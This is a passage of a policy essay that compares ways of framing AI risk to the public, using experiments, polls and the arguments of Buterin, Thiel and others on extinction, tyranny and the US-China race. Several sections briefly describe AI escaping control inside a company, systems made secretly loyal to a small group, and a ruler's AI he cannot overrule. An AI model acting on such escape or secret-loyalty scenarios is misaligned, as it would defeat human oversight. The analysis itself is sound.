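The exception is the second experiment, in which people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. The result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (corrected p = 0.051), which does not prove there was no effect. Biased hiring may seem less serious to someone who has just read about the end of humanity. But the same headlines also seemed to make people in that experiment think immediate harms were more likely.

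The third experiment did not reproduce the drop in perceived impact. Its p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a fall of 0.42. A simple average of the two experiments gives a fall of about 0.16 points, with a margin of error of roughly 0.2. Hoes and Gilardi's title is a little too strong, because their data make a large distraction effect unlikely but do not rule out a small one on this measure.

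Participants in the experiments could also express high concern about every risk at once, because rating extinction highly did not limit how highly they could rate bias or misinformation. Space on a newspaper's front page and time in a parliament are limited, so someone who believes that extinction distracts from present harms could accept every number in the table and still think that hearings on extinction displace hearings on wrongful arrests.

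### How the two studies fit together

Extinction ranked last in the MaxDiff survey, while Hoes and Gilardi found that extinction headlines change beliefs. These results do not conflict, because the survey ranked messages against each other and Hoes and Gilardi measured how much one kind of message changed beliefs.

Suppose a woman thinks AI has a 60% chance of eliminating her job and a 2% chance of causing human extinction. Reading five headlines leads her to raise the second figure to 6%, but she will still choose the jobs message as more compelling. Similarly, whichever headlines they had read, Hoes and Gilardi's participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

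Neither study shows which message would increase support for a particular law more. In a randomized test, the jobs message might do best because people find it compelling, or the extinction message might do best because most people have already heard about job losses and would learn more from hearing about a less familiar danger.

### Everyday worries as a route to rules against catastrophe

Trippenbach and colleagues hope that public anger about everyday harms will produce laws that also reduce catastrophic risk. They mainly argue that politicians can ignore people's worries about AI because the issue has low salience.

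In a poll of 3,008 registered American voters from late May and early June 2026, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two, which leaves only about 2% who did both. Roughly one in 14 of those who expected extinction therefore named AI as a top-two issue, so they were hardly more likely to do so than voters in general. The poll was taken before many of that year's most prominent warnings and incidents.

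This supports the view that believing AI could cause extinction does not by itself make AI a top issue for voters, but believing that AI destroys jobs had not done so either. In a Fox News poll from April 2026, 56% of voters said AI mostly hurts job creation and 21% said it helps. Most voters already held this view, yet few considered AI a top issue, so another message about jobs may not be enough to make it one.

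Trippenbach and colleagues' best evidence for their strategy comes from Google searches. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the extinction warnings of 2023 and that year's summit in Britain, then rose in August 2025 after news of Adam Raine's death. But this difference may have more to do with the kind of event than with its theme, since a death can affect people in ways an open letter does not. Trippenbach and colleagues also caution that searches are volatile and do not necessarily predict lasting political activity.

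They then argue that laws passed for one reason can serve another. Public alarm about chatbots and suicide could lead to safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers, which could also reduce larger dangers. Some people on both sides of the extinction debate agree that the problems overlap. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, take extinction seriously and argue that work on current problems could help prevent it. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* rejects the focus on extinction but makes much the same point about present concerns.

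The obvious danger is that a campaign about children wins a law that protects only children. Trippenbach and colleagues recognise this and mention age restrictions, parental controls and content warnings as measures that might satisfy the public without giving regulators any lasting ability to oversee AI companies. How much a rule helps with both problems depends on its details:

| Rule | Harm to children from chatbots | Loss of control |
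|---|---|---|
| Age limits | Keeps some children away from risky products | Does nothing about a system that escapes inside a company |
| Legal liability | Gives companies a reason to prevent harm | Weaker, because a company cannot pay for a loss larger than its assets |
| Tests before release | Helps if testers look at long conversations with teenagers | Helps if testers look for dangerous abilities, and if the rule covers models a company keeps for itself |
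| Protection for whistleblowers | Helps | Helps |

So campaigners who raise alarm about children in the hope of reducing catastrophic risk also have to ask for the measures in the lower half of the table and insist on the details. That will be hard if the supporters they have recruited would be content with age limits. Trippenbach and colleagues say campaigners must deliberately connect each everyday harm to the need for broader oversight, and warn that the industry may dismiss such campaigns as moral panic.

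The strategy also depends on the audience. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend concentrating on two groups that are more politically active than average, which they call Tech-Positive Urbanites and World Guardians. The Urbanites use AI a lot and worry about losing work to it. The Guardians are older and better off, and feel less threatened at work. Among the Guardians, 57% worry about AI making decisions in war and 54% about AI in politics, compared with 49% who worry about it replacing human relationships. A campaign only about jobs and children would miss some of their larger concerns.

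### Whether it is honest

Some people will feel deceived if they join a campaign about jobs and later discover that its organisers were mainly worried about extinction. But choosing what to emphasise is not in itself dishonest. For example, a doctor who wants a patient to stop smoking may talk about the cost of cigarettes because the patient cares about money. As long as the doctor describes the cost accurately, the patient learns something true and useful.

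Supporters have good reason to object if a campaign's aims conflict with their own. Suppose a union backs a campaign because it promises to protect jobs, and the organisers then drop the job protections in exchange for a limit on the size of AI models. The union did not get what it supported. But a parent who signs a petition for independent audits and gets audits that protect children has lost nothing, even if the organisers were also worried about another danger. A useful test is whether supporters would still have joined if they had known all the organisers' reasons.

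Trippenbach and colleagues raise a second problem of honesty when they discuss why stories of chatbots and suicide are so powerful. People judge how common something is by how easily they can think of an example, so a vivid death leads them to overestimate the number of such deaths. Trippenbach and colleagues recognise this but consider such stories useful for raising the importance of AI "regardless of how common they may be". A campaigner who relies on that error misleads people about the present harm, even if every detail of the story is accurate. Giving the best available figure with the story would avoid this, but might weaken the story's effect.

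Concealing the larger concern is also risky, because the plan to use everyday worries to build support for rules against catastrophe is public, and an opponent can quote it to the parents and workers the campaign has recruited. Concealment may also gain little. If Hoes and Gilardi are right, people who hear about extinction still worry about jobs and misinformation, so a campaign could mention both. But their experiments tested extinction headlines on their own, and a leaflet that discusses both school chatbots and human extinction might seem less credible to some readers.

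The research firm Engagious tested a combined message with conservative and liberal focus groups in July and August 2026. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the argument for safety rules that worked with both audiences began with current problems, such as jobs and harm to children, and ended by openly raising the risk of catastrophe.

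## Totalitarian control and concentrated power as the danger

Someone who finds rebellious machines absurd may still worry about what a government or company could do with obedient ones. The totalitarian frame appeals to this worry by presenting the danger as a state, company or small group using AI to dominate everyone else. But the warning does not support any particular policy. Depending on whom they distrust, listeners may conclude that AI companies need strict limits, that companies in democracies should develop AI faster, or that governments should leave the industry alone.

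### What people mean by AI tyranny

Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, define power as an actor's ability to get the outcomes it wants, even when others resist. They call a concentration of power extreme when AI lets one actor or a small group severely disempower most people, in a way that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse. People who use the totalitarian frame may have any of four dangers in mind, and some versions of these dangers fall well short of that definition.

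| Danger | What happens | What AI contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance state | A government watches everybody and punishes dissent | Software does the work of a huge number of informers and censors |
| Permanent regime | Nobody can remove the government any longer | AI replaces the officials, soldiers and workers whose cooperation rulers used to need |
| Seizure of power | A small group takes over a country | The group alone controls the best systems, or has made them secretly loyal to it |
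| Dominance by a company | Governments can't afford to refuse what the company wants | Public services and businesses depend on its models or computers |

Extensive surveillance does not guarantee that a regime will last. East Germany had one of the most thorough secret police forces in history, but it lost control of its border in 1989, when guards let the crowds through instead of shooting. Stead and Hobbs list other things that have ended regimes, including the leader's death, a revolt by generals or senior officials, and pressure from stronger rivals. AI could weaken most of these checks. A ruler with machines that reliably follow his orders has less to fear from his generals, and the values he builds into those machines could outlast him.

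A company could become dominant legally, without a coup. According to Stead and Hobbs, Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Jackson and Woolley (2025) warn in *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy* that AI may further concentrate wealth and power until only the façade of democracy remains. A large market share is still far from tyranny, since these three companies have to obey courts and compete with each other. That share would become more dangerous if a government could no longer function without one supplier.

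All four dangers differ from AI itself taking control. An AI that always did exactly what its owner told it would never escape human control, but it would be an ideal servant for a dictator. Better methods for making AI obedient therefore reduce the danger of AI taking control but may increase the other four. *All Watched Over* (2026) covers both kinds of danger with a single principle, that no person or AI system should have a monopoly on intelligence. This appealing principle obscures the fact that the two kinds need different remedies. Safety tests might catch a system that disobeys, but they will not stop a president from misusing one that passed. One kind of danger can also lead to the other, if a ruler hands his police force to an AI and later finds he can't overrule it.

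### Why the frame may reach sceptics

A warning that a dictator could use AI to stay in power avoids Andreessen's main objection to extinction warnings, which is that AI is not alive and has no drive to survive. The listener has to believe only that some people seek power and will use whatever tools they can get. Twentieth-century history also provides real examples of totalitarian regimes and their victims, which matters if Trippenbach and colleagues are right that people respond poorly to extinction partly because they have never experienced anything like it.

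The frame can also build on distrust that people already feel. A speaker can warn an audience that fears the state about a government, and one that fears big business about a technology company.

The most believable versions of the concentrated-power argument give the least support for special caution about AI. A person who expects AI to remain a normal technology can readily accept that police will misuse facial recognition, but ordinary rules such as privacy laws and limits on police cameras could address that. A permanent totalitarian regime would justify much stricter precautions, because nobody could correct the mistake afterwards. To believe in this danger, a listener has to expect AI that can replace soldiers and officials, even if they don't expect it to rebel. That is close to expecting AI to outperform people at most tasks.

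### Buterin's case to technology enthusiasts

The best-known attempt to use this frame on people who love technology is *My techno-optimism*, a November 2023 essay by Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Writing a month after Andreessen published his manifesto, Buterin starts by agreeing with much of it. He says that technology has added decades to human life and that delaying progress by even ten years would be extremely harmful.

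Buterin then argues that progress does not automatically fix the problems it causes. The ozone layer, for example, is recovering because governments agreed to protect it. He also argues that AI differs from earlier inventions because it is a new kind of mind that might overtake ours, and that it could kill everyone. Even a friendly superintelligence might leave people with no more say over the world than pets have.

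Buterin's argument about tyranny begins with the Chinese proverb that the sky is high and the emperor is far away. Even brutal emperors could not be everywhere or watch everyone, so opponents always had somewhere to hide and regroup. Modern transport made distance matter less, and AI could let rulers watch everyone. Police could let a protest go ahead and quietly find the participants afterwards. Robot armies would remove the risk that soldiers refuse to fire. Buterin notes that OpenAI served over 100 million customers with 500 employees, and he fears that similar tools would let a 500-person elite, or even a five-person board, rule a country.

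The comparison with OpenAI is loose, because its customers came voluntarily while a ruler has to control people who resist. But it makes the possibility easy to picture for readers who work in software and have seen small teams run enormous services.

Buterin's remedy is "d/acc", where "d" stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential, and "acc" for acceleration. He wants people to speed up technologies, such as clean indoor air, open-source vaccines and secure software, that protect everyone without giving more power to a central authority. He thinks the AI safety movement mostly tells developers to stop, while accelerationists tell them they are already heroes. He instead offers developers something useful and profitable to build. In terms of Witte's theory of fear appeals, he pairs the threat with a remedy readers can act on. He also explains to accelerationists, libertarians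 and public-health advocates in turn how d/acc fits what they already believe.

The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which interviewed Buterin on its podcast, describes the essay as a rare text that won praise both from people who wanted to speed up AI and from their opponents. This evidence is anecdotal, and the two groups may have been praising different parts of the essay. An accelerationist could enjoy the defence of progress and pass over the warning. However, the essay does include the disputed claim about extinction, which Steinhardt's blog posts for machine-learning researchers leave out.

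### What Buterin would do if time were short

Some people in AI safety replied that defensive technology would come too late if superintelligence were only a few years away. In *d/acc* (2025), Buterin calls this the most compelling argument against his essay and says which rules he would accept in that case.

He prefers legal liability. Users would pay for damage their AI causes, which would push companies to sell tools that people can control. Many users could not afford to pay for a catastrophe, so he would also hold the companies that develop or run the AI liable. A less familiar idea is to charge the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks, which would give hospitals and power companies a reason to secure their computers.

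If liability were not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Industrial AI hardware would contain a chip that let it run only if three international bodies each provided a signature every week. The same signatures would work for every machine, so the bodies could not keep a favoured company running while shutting down its rivals. Consumer laptops would be exempt.

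This is a clever answer to favouritism, but it doesn't abolish central power. Any one of the three bodies could halt industrial AI everywhere by refusing to sign, which would make each of them worth bribing or capturing. The pause could also fail to cover militaries, which Buterin thinks are the most likely source of a superintelligence disaster, because he expects governments to exempt them from safety rules.

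By March 2026, Buterin had become more suspicious of political campaigns for AI safety. CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety* reports his criticism of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that had raised about $500 million from cryptocurrency he donated in 2021. He wrote that well-funded political action can lead to solutions that are "both authoritarian and fragile". Governments might ban open-source AI, for example, or put one approved company in charge. He had first argued for caution about AI because he feared concentrated power, and the same fear now led him to criticise some of the people calling for caution.

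### From the fear of tyranny to limits on developers

The most direct conclusion is that nobody should be allowed to build a system that would let them dominate everyone else. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a July 2026 proposal from the AI Futures Project to delay superintelligence until 2040. The proposal would slow research, require more transparency from AI companies and spread power across more companies and countries.

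In 2023, Buterin ran nine polls asking his social media followers whether they would rather have a single group get highly advanced AI ten years before anyone else or have everyone wait ten years. The group was a company, a government or an international body, depending on the poll. A majority chose to wait in all nine polls, by at least two to one in seven of them. The polls were small, and people who follow a cryptocurrency founder are probably more hostile to central power than most. The polls also didn't include the option of letting everybody build AI at once, which many respondents might have preferred.

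This inference is weakest where it moves from "no one should have this power" to a rule that somebody has to enforce. A regulator that decides who may build advanced AI gains power of its own, and a licence that only large companies can afford protects them from competition.

Spreading power more widely has its own problems. Buterin doubts that a balance between many AI developers would last, since a system that improves itself could pull far ahead of the others. He knows from Ethereum how much work such a balance takes. Its developers wanted no single program to run most of the network, and it took a deliberate effort to bring the leading program's share from above 70% to below 45%. Having more developers also increases the chance that one of them loses control of its system.

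### From the fear of tyranny to a faster race

Other people worry mainly that a foreign dictatorship would use advanced AI to dominate the world. They argue that democracies must develop it first, so any rule that slows their companies is dangerous.

This inference assumes that the winner will be and remain trustworthy. Buterin makes this objection to enthusiasm about military technology in general, which he thinks requires a bet on the dominant power's morals now and in the future. An elected government that wins the race could use the same systems against its own citizens, and the company that built them could use them against the government. The argument also leaves out the risk of losing control of the systems, and winning may not protect anybody if hurrying makes such an accident more likely.

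### From the fear of tyranny to no regulation

Peter Thiel, a billionaire investor and ally of President Trump, reaches the opposite conclusion to the AI Futures Project. The New World's *Peter Thiel and the Antichrist* reports that Thiel told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that people who discuss existential risks should also discuss the risk of a totalitarian world state. *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*, a sympathetic essay, quotes him as saying in the same interview that one-world governance is people's "default political solution" to existential risks, and that the Antichrist would take over by talking about Armageddon "nonstop".

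The Antichrist is the deceiver whom some Christians expect to rule the world before its end. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Thiel imagines this figure as a self-described protector who promises peace, safety and an end to technological risk. In an essay with Sam Wolfe that July, Thiel described a technocrat who harmonises regulations and uses existential risk to justify sweeping authority.

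Thiel's argument does not depend on the theology. If people are afraid enough of extinction, they may accept worldwide control as the only protection. A world government would have no outside rivals, and dissidents would have no other country to flee to, so if it became a tyranny, the tyranny might never end. Thiel therefore argues that rules that promise safety from AI could lead to something as bad as the disaster they are supposed to prevent.

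The weakest step in Thiel's argument is from regulation to world government. Countries have agreed to protect the ozone layer and to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, and neither agreement produced a world state. Thiel may accept some cooperation of this kind, since the Hoover Institution's summary of another interview mentions his support for "balanced globalization". If he does, his argument rules out only the most extreme measures and can't show whether a particular law, such as one requiring safety tests, goes too far.

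A better version of the argument doesn't depend on Thiel's beliefs. It builds on Kapoor and Narayanan's point that governments would need ever harsher powers to keep dangerous models from spreading. When AI needs enormous data centres, inspectors can watch those and ignore everyone else. Stead and Hobbs estimate that one Taiwanese company makes about 90% of the most advanced chips, so governments know where to look. But the cost of training a model with a given level of ability can fall quickly. Buterin notes that a Californian bill from 2024 covered new models that cost over $100 million to train, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek soon trained an excellent one for $6 million. To keep up, regulators would have to watch more and more people. The extreme would be a hypothetical world that Buterin cites, in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" that continuously uploads video and sound for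 machines to interpret.

Even this version considers only the tyranny that could come from regulation. Without rules, a company or a government might use AI to seize power, and a catastrophe might frighten people into granting emergency powers they would otherwise refuse. A fair comparison has to include all of these. Fortune (2026) objects on more personal grounds that Thiel's Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate him. Thiel's financial interest is a good reason to check his argument carefully, but it does not show where the argument goes wrong.

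### How worried Americans are about it

Travis M.'s *Study Report* describes a survey of 403 Americans that Clearer Thinking, a website about psychology and decision-making, ran in October 2025. Participants rated 16 possible concerns about AI, shown in random order, from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). The table shows where some of the concerns ranked by average score.

| Rank | Concern |
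|---|---|
| 1 | Misinformation, including deepfakes |
| 2 | Scams and manipulation of individuals |
| 3 | Authoritarian control |
| 4 | Loss of jobs |
| 5 | Concentration of power |
| 7 | Handing more and more control to AI |
| 11 | Inequality |
| 13 | Superintelligence |
| 16 | Suffering of AI systems |

The top three scored clearly above everything from fifth place down. Below the top three, many neighbouring scores were too close to rank with confidence, so the two-place gap between concentration of power and handing control to AI is little evidence of a real difference.

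The lead of authoritarian control over superintelligence is more robust, but the survey's wording may have contributed to it. The survey called superintelligence "hypothetical", whereas its longer description of authoritarian control mentioned a real arrest in China after facial recognition identified a man in a stadium crowd. The items also don't clearly separate human tyranny from loss of control. The longer text on superintelligence raised the possibility that one person could use it to control the world, while the text on handing control to AI was mostly about advertisements and video recommendations.

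Conservatives were slightly less worried than progressives about inequality (a correlation of −0.22), but political views had no notable link with worry about authoritarian control or concentrated power. A speaker who wants to warn a politically mixed audience about AI companies may therefore do better to talk about their power than their wealth. However, the survey described those who might impose authoritarian control only as "regimes or powerful entities". A conservative could picture a federal agency and a progressive a technology billionaire, so they could give identical scores but disagree about what to do.

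The study also allows a rough estimate of how many people the frame could add. People who worried about one thing tended to worry about the others, and the average correlation between two concerns was 0.48. If worries about authoritarian control and superintelligence are correlated to that degree, and both scores follow a bell curve, then among the third of people least worried about superintelligence, about 28% would still worry more than average about authoritarian control. That is nearly one person in ten overall, which would be useful to a campaign but too few to create a new majority.

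These ratings measure concern, not whether a message about tyranny would change anyone's mind. In a small experiment within the survey, about half the participants read only a one-sentence definition of each concern, and the rest also read the longer description with examples. The longer texts raised average concern by 0.14 points, which was not statistically significant. Travis M. concludes that more detail does not meaningfully increase concern, but the sample is too small to be sure. Based on how widely people's scores varied, the margin of error was about 0.18 points, so the true effect could be as high as 0.3 points. In standard deviations, that would be slightly more than the average effect Tannenbaum and colleagues found for fear appeals.

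Studies of other messages provide little evidence about this framing. Roniger's articles about catastrophe mentioned both misuse and loss of control, so her results cannot show which of the two moved readers. None of Trippenbach and colleagues' six themes was about tyranny, and the closest one, inequality, did poorly.

A direct test would randomly assign people to read about an AI that a president uses to stay in office forever, one that a company uses to dominate the government, or one that escapes everyone's control. The three stories would have to be equally vivid and describe equally permanent outcomes. The test would also need to ask about several policies, including a licensing law, public money for a faster race and an international treaty. Measuring concern alone would show little about which policies people support, since Thiel and the AI Futures Project are both very concerned.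 Average support for one law could mislead too. If a story about tyranny persuaded 15 of every 100 readers to support the licensing law and turned 12 others against it, support would rise by only three points, even though 27 people had changed their minds.

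## Shared danger and the race with China

Americans who fear that a foreign dictatorship will win control of AI usually have China in mind. The race frame presents AI as a contest between countries, usually the United States and China, that one of them must win, so restraint looks like defeat. The shared-danger frame presents AI risk as a threat to all countries that they can reduce only together, which gives rivals a reason to cooperate.

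### Why a shared danger may not be enough

Suppose two countries each choose between racing and being careful. Using invented numbers, say the winner gains 50 points and the other country loses 50. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. A disaster would take 100 points from each country, and its probability is 40% if only one country races and 50% if both do. The table shows the points one country can expect from each choice.

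| Its choice | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Race, if disaster is impossible | +50 | 0 |
| Be careful, if disaster is impossible | 0 | −50 |
| Race, if disaster is possible | −10 | −50 |
| Be careful, if disaster is possible | 0 | −70 |

If disaster is impossible, racing is better by 50 points whatever the rival does. If disaster is possible and the rival is careful, being careful is better, because racing is worth 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 100 = −10, while both countries get 0 if both are careful. If the rival races, being careful is still the worse choice.

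To persuade an official who doesn't trust the other side, a campaigner therefore also has to explain how each country could check that the other was keeping its promises.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give three reasons not to race: the other country might win, the race might cause a war, and people might lose control of AI. The first reason can persuade people who care only about their own country, but it can also make them want to race harder.

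### Zhang and Dafoe's experiment

The political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested several of these messages in a survey that the Center for the Governance of AI (2019) published in January 2019. YouGov had questioned 2,000 American adults in June 2018. Everyone read that an "AI arms race" was beginning, in which the United States and China were investing billions of dollars in systems for surveillance, weapons and propaganda. About a quarter read nothing else. The others were randomly assigned one of three short additions:

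- **Nationalist:** Some military and technology leaders wanted the government to invest much more in AI to stay ahead of China. A leaked memo by a senior American official warned that China had the basic components for winning.
- **Risk of war:** The two countries might rush to deploy military systems they could not fully understand or control, and cyber and nuclear weapons might then escalate a conflict automatically. Elon Musk called national competition over AI the "most likely cause of World War Three".
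- **Common humanity:** The description of the danger was the same, but the closing quotation came from the physicist Stephen Hawking. He warned that AI could be "the worst event in the history of our civilization" but said researchers could also create it "for the good of the world".

Participants then rated two statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to keep up with China, "even if doing so may exacerbate the arms race". The other was that the United States should make a serious effort to work with China to address the dangers of a race, even if that meant giving up some American advantages.

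| Article | Agree with military investment | Average score | Agree with cooperation | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 0.61 | 49% | 0.55 |
| Nationalist | 48% | 0.54 | 46% | 0.46 |
| Risk of war (Musk) | 46% | 0.45 | 50% | 0.61 |
| Common humanity (Hawking) | 50% | 0.60 | 51% | 0.60 |

Only the Musk article clearly moved opinion, by lowering support for military investment. Zhang and Dafoe report that agreement fell "by 27%" but give no unit. The figure matches the relative fall in the average score, from 0.613 to 0.446, if "don't know" answers count as the overall average, which is how Zhang and Dafoe treated them. That fall is only about a sixth of a point on a scale four points long. The 27% cannot mean percentage points, because the answers in the Center for the Governance of AI's *Topline questionnaire* show that the share who agreed fell by only three points. In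 their Center for the Governance of AI summary, Zhang and Dafoe say the article "slightly decreases" support.

Even this small effect is uncertain. A rough calculation from the published answers gives a p-value of about 0.02, but Zhang and Dafoe made six such comparisons (three articles times two statements), and chance alone would produce at least one result this strong roughly one time in ten.

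The experiment also can't show that appeals to common humanity fail. The Musk and Hawking articles differ only in their closing quotations, but those differ in several ways. Musk blamed competition between countries and predicted a world war, so his readers had a direct reason to oppose more military spending. Hawking spoke about AI in general and ended hopefully. Readers may also have trusted one man more than the other. Apart from "our civilization" and "the good of the world", the Hawking article contained little about what Americans and Chinese have in common.

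A cleaner test would use one speaker who had made both arguments, keep the level of hope the same in both, and include a group that read nothing about a race. Everyone in Zhang and Dafoe's survey, including the control group, started with the race frame, so the weak results for the nationalist article don't show that the frame itself has no effect.

Support for building more military AI was almost unrelated to support for cooperating with China. The Center for the Governance of AI's *Additional data analysis results* gives a correlation of −0.05, and −0.12 among people who read the Musk article. Many Americans apparently saw no conflict between the two policies. In the Center's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, Zhang and Dafoe suggest testing messages that explain how military investment could make cooperation less likely.

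### How the race frame reached Washington

In 2018, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* that talk of a race could be dangerous even if no race was under way. Developers who believe they are in a race may cut corners on safety, and governments may become less willing to talk to each other. These reactions could start a real race.

American fears of such a race had grown the year before, when China's government announced a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on research with Ó hÉigeartaigh, traces what Americans then used the argument for.

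| Year | Who cited competition with China | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, testifying after a privacy scandal | Freedom to innovate in areas such as facial recognition |
| 2021 | A national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google | Five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, and tighter export controls |
| 2022 onwards | The Biden administration | Limits on China's access to advanced chips |
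| 2024 | A campaign funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz | Defeat of California's AI safety bill |
| 2025 | David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser | Fewer rules, and wide use of American AI technology abroad |

The race frame supported opposite policies on chips. Biden's officials thought the first country to build AGI might gain a lasting advantage, so they tried to keep the best chips from China. Sacks thought the United States would win if the world ran on American technology, and he preferred that Chinese AI systems run on American chips.

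Some people who worry about catastrophic risk also helped spread the race frame. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for tighter export controls and warned that China could overtake the United States economically and militarily if it built powerful AI first. Transformer also names organisations funded by Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, among those that seem to have shaped Biden's policy. It discloses that the foundation is its main funder.

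Some of those who warned about China had financial motives. Defence contractors who did so won large contracts, and a former American official concluded that OpenAI's early claims about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" were a sales pitch. But knowing who used an argument is not enough to determine how much it changed policy. Officials had other reasons to worry, including DeepSeek's release of its strong R1 model in January 2025.

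In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for citing the race with China as a reason to oppose safety rules. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President Vance warned that "excessive regulation" could kill the AI industry as it was taking off. That May, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI rules, and supporters said the country would lose the race to China without it. The ban never became law. *The U.S. May Lose the AI Race Because of An Unchecked Techno-Panic* (Castro) makes a related argument about public opinion.

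Abiri thinks the Regulation Sacrifice depends on three assumptions: that a technological lead will last, that rules seriously slow innovation, and that moving faster without rules makes a country safer. He disputes the first by noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. If a lead disappears that quickly, he argues, it's not worth giving up safety rules to get it.

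A supporter of the race could draw the opposite conclusion from the same figures, since even a short delay can erase a narrow lead. Abiri's second point, that good rules can help innovation, is also uncertain because much of the research he cites concerns environmental regulation. His case is strongest on the third assumption, since being the first to build an AI system that could help terrorists make a biological weapon would not protect a country from that weapon.

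### The case that the rivalry is real

The rivalry with China exists, although companies can exaggerate it. In *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, the human rights researcher Wang (2026) describes AI in China as a state-led project. The government treats it as a strategic capability, central to economic modernisation and geopolitical competition. In 2025, President Xi Jinping urged officials to mobilise national resources to spread AI through the economy. The authorities also stopped the American firm Meta from buying Manus, a Chinese AI company, on national security grounds.

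China's progress in AI can matter to the United States even if China is not trying to build superintelligence. A system built to improve factories may also help find weaknesses in foreign computers or direct drones. China's leaders could also change their goals later, and the country would then benefit from the chips, engineers and power stations it already had. An American official can reasonably worry about China's progress without believing AI companies' advertisements.

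However, this case supports competition in general more than a sprint towards superintelligence. Transformer points out that China's main AI strategy, called AI+, focuses on using AI in industry and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a national AGI project would probably require. The heads of several Chinese companies do want to build AGI, but their companies have invested far less than American ones. Rendall and colleagues likewise concluded in October 2026 that China did not yet appear intent on racing to superintelligence.

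China could have a secret project that its published plans don't mention, and a shortage of chips may explain some of its restraint. But if each government assumes the worst about the other, both may race even though neither wants to. American officials can take the rivalry seriously and still try to find out what China is building.

### Polls on safety and American leadership

Surveys from 2025 and 2026 seem to give contradictory answers about how much Americans care about winning the AI race. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) concludes that the public broadly shares the White House's view of AI as a race. By contrast, Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports that Gallup's 2025 survey found overwhelming support for safety rules, even if they slow AI development. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety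 (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* describes a similar preference in two polls by the firm Change Research. Jones's *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (2026) covers another survey for the news site Semafor.

| Survey | What people rated or chose between | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, spring 2025, 2,000 adults | How much it matters that the United States is "the world leader in AI development and use" | 72% gave at least 6 out of 10, and 37% gave 10 |
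| RAND, same survey | How concerned they would be "if China became the world leader in AI" | 72% gave at least 6 out of 10, and 38% gave 10 |
| Gallup, 2025 | Whether it is important for the United States to have "more advanced AI technology than other countries" | 79% said it is |
| Gallup, same survey | Keeping "rules for AI safety and data security" even if AI develops more slowly, or developing AI "as quickly as possible" even with fewer such rules | 80% chose rules and 9% chose speed |
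| Change Research, March 2025, 2,299 voters | Stricter rules at home, "even if it made American companies less competitive globally" | A majority chose stricter rules |
| Change Research, April 2026, 2,702 voters | Stricter rules, "even if it means potentially ceding the lead in AI to China" | A majority chose stricter rules |
| Survey reported by Jones, March 2026 | Support for AI guardrails, and the importance of America leading China in technology | Guardrails were more popular |

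The quotations from Change Research are Swartz's descriptions of the choices. Republicans were more opposed to regulation than other voters, but more of them wanted it than opposed it.

RAND's questions involved no trade-offs. Someone can rate the importance of American leadership 10 out of 10 and still refuse to give up safety tests for it. The results therefore show that people want the United States to lead, but not what they would give up for that.

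Gallup found that 79% of people think an American lead is important and 80% would keep the rules, so at least 59% must hold both views. Change Research also found in March 2025 that most voters wanted to maintain America's lead and slow China's AI development. When voters had to choose, most put rules first.

A voter can consistently hold both views. She may think that rules barely slow companies down, or that safer products will sell better. She may also want the United States to lead so that it can set the rules. A June 2024 poll of 1,040 Americans by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution, included an option close to this last view. TIME reported that 50% wanted the United States to use its advantage to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, by enforcing safety restrictions and tests, while 23% wanted to build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China.

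The wording probably made it easier to choose safety in some of these polls. Gallup asked about keeping rules, which may sound more moderate than adding new ones, and combined AI safety with data security. It also mentioned slower development but not the possibility of China winning the race. Change Research did mention China, but "potentially ceding the lead" lets respondents hope that the United States would stay ahead. Voters might accept a 10% chance of falling behind but not a 90% chance. Pollsters could test how much the size of the setback matters by telling different groups that rules would put the United States three months, one year or five years behind.

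The polls' backers had different interests. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative groups that wants limits on AI, paid for the survey in Semafor. Gallup's partner was the Special Competitive Studies Project, which, according to Transformer, seems to have helped shape Biden's policy towards China, as does Schmidt. The preference for rules in Gallup's poll is therefore harder to dismiss as the work of safety campaigners.

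*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that people in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international to national regulation of AI. Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national regulation. Presenting AI as a shared danger may therefore be least persuasive in the United States and China, the two countries whose cooperation is most needed.

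### How China presents the danger

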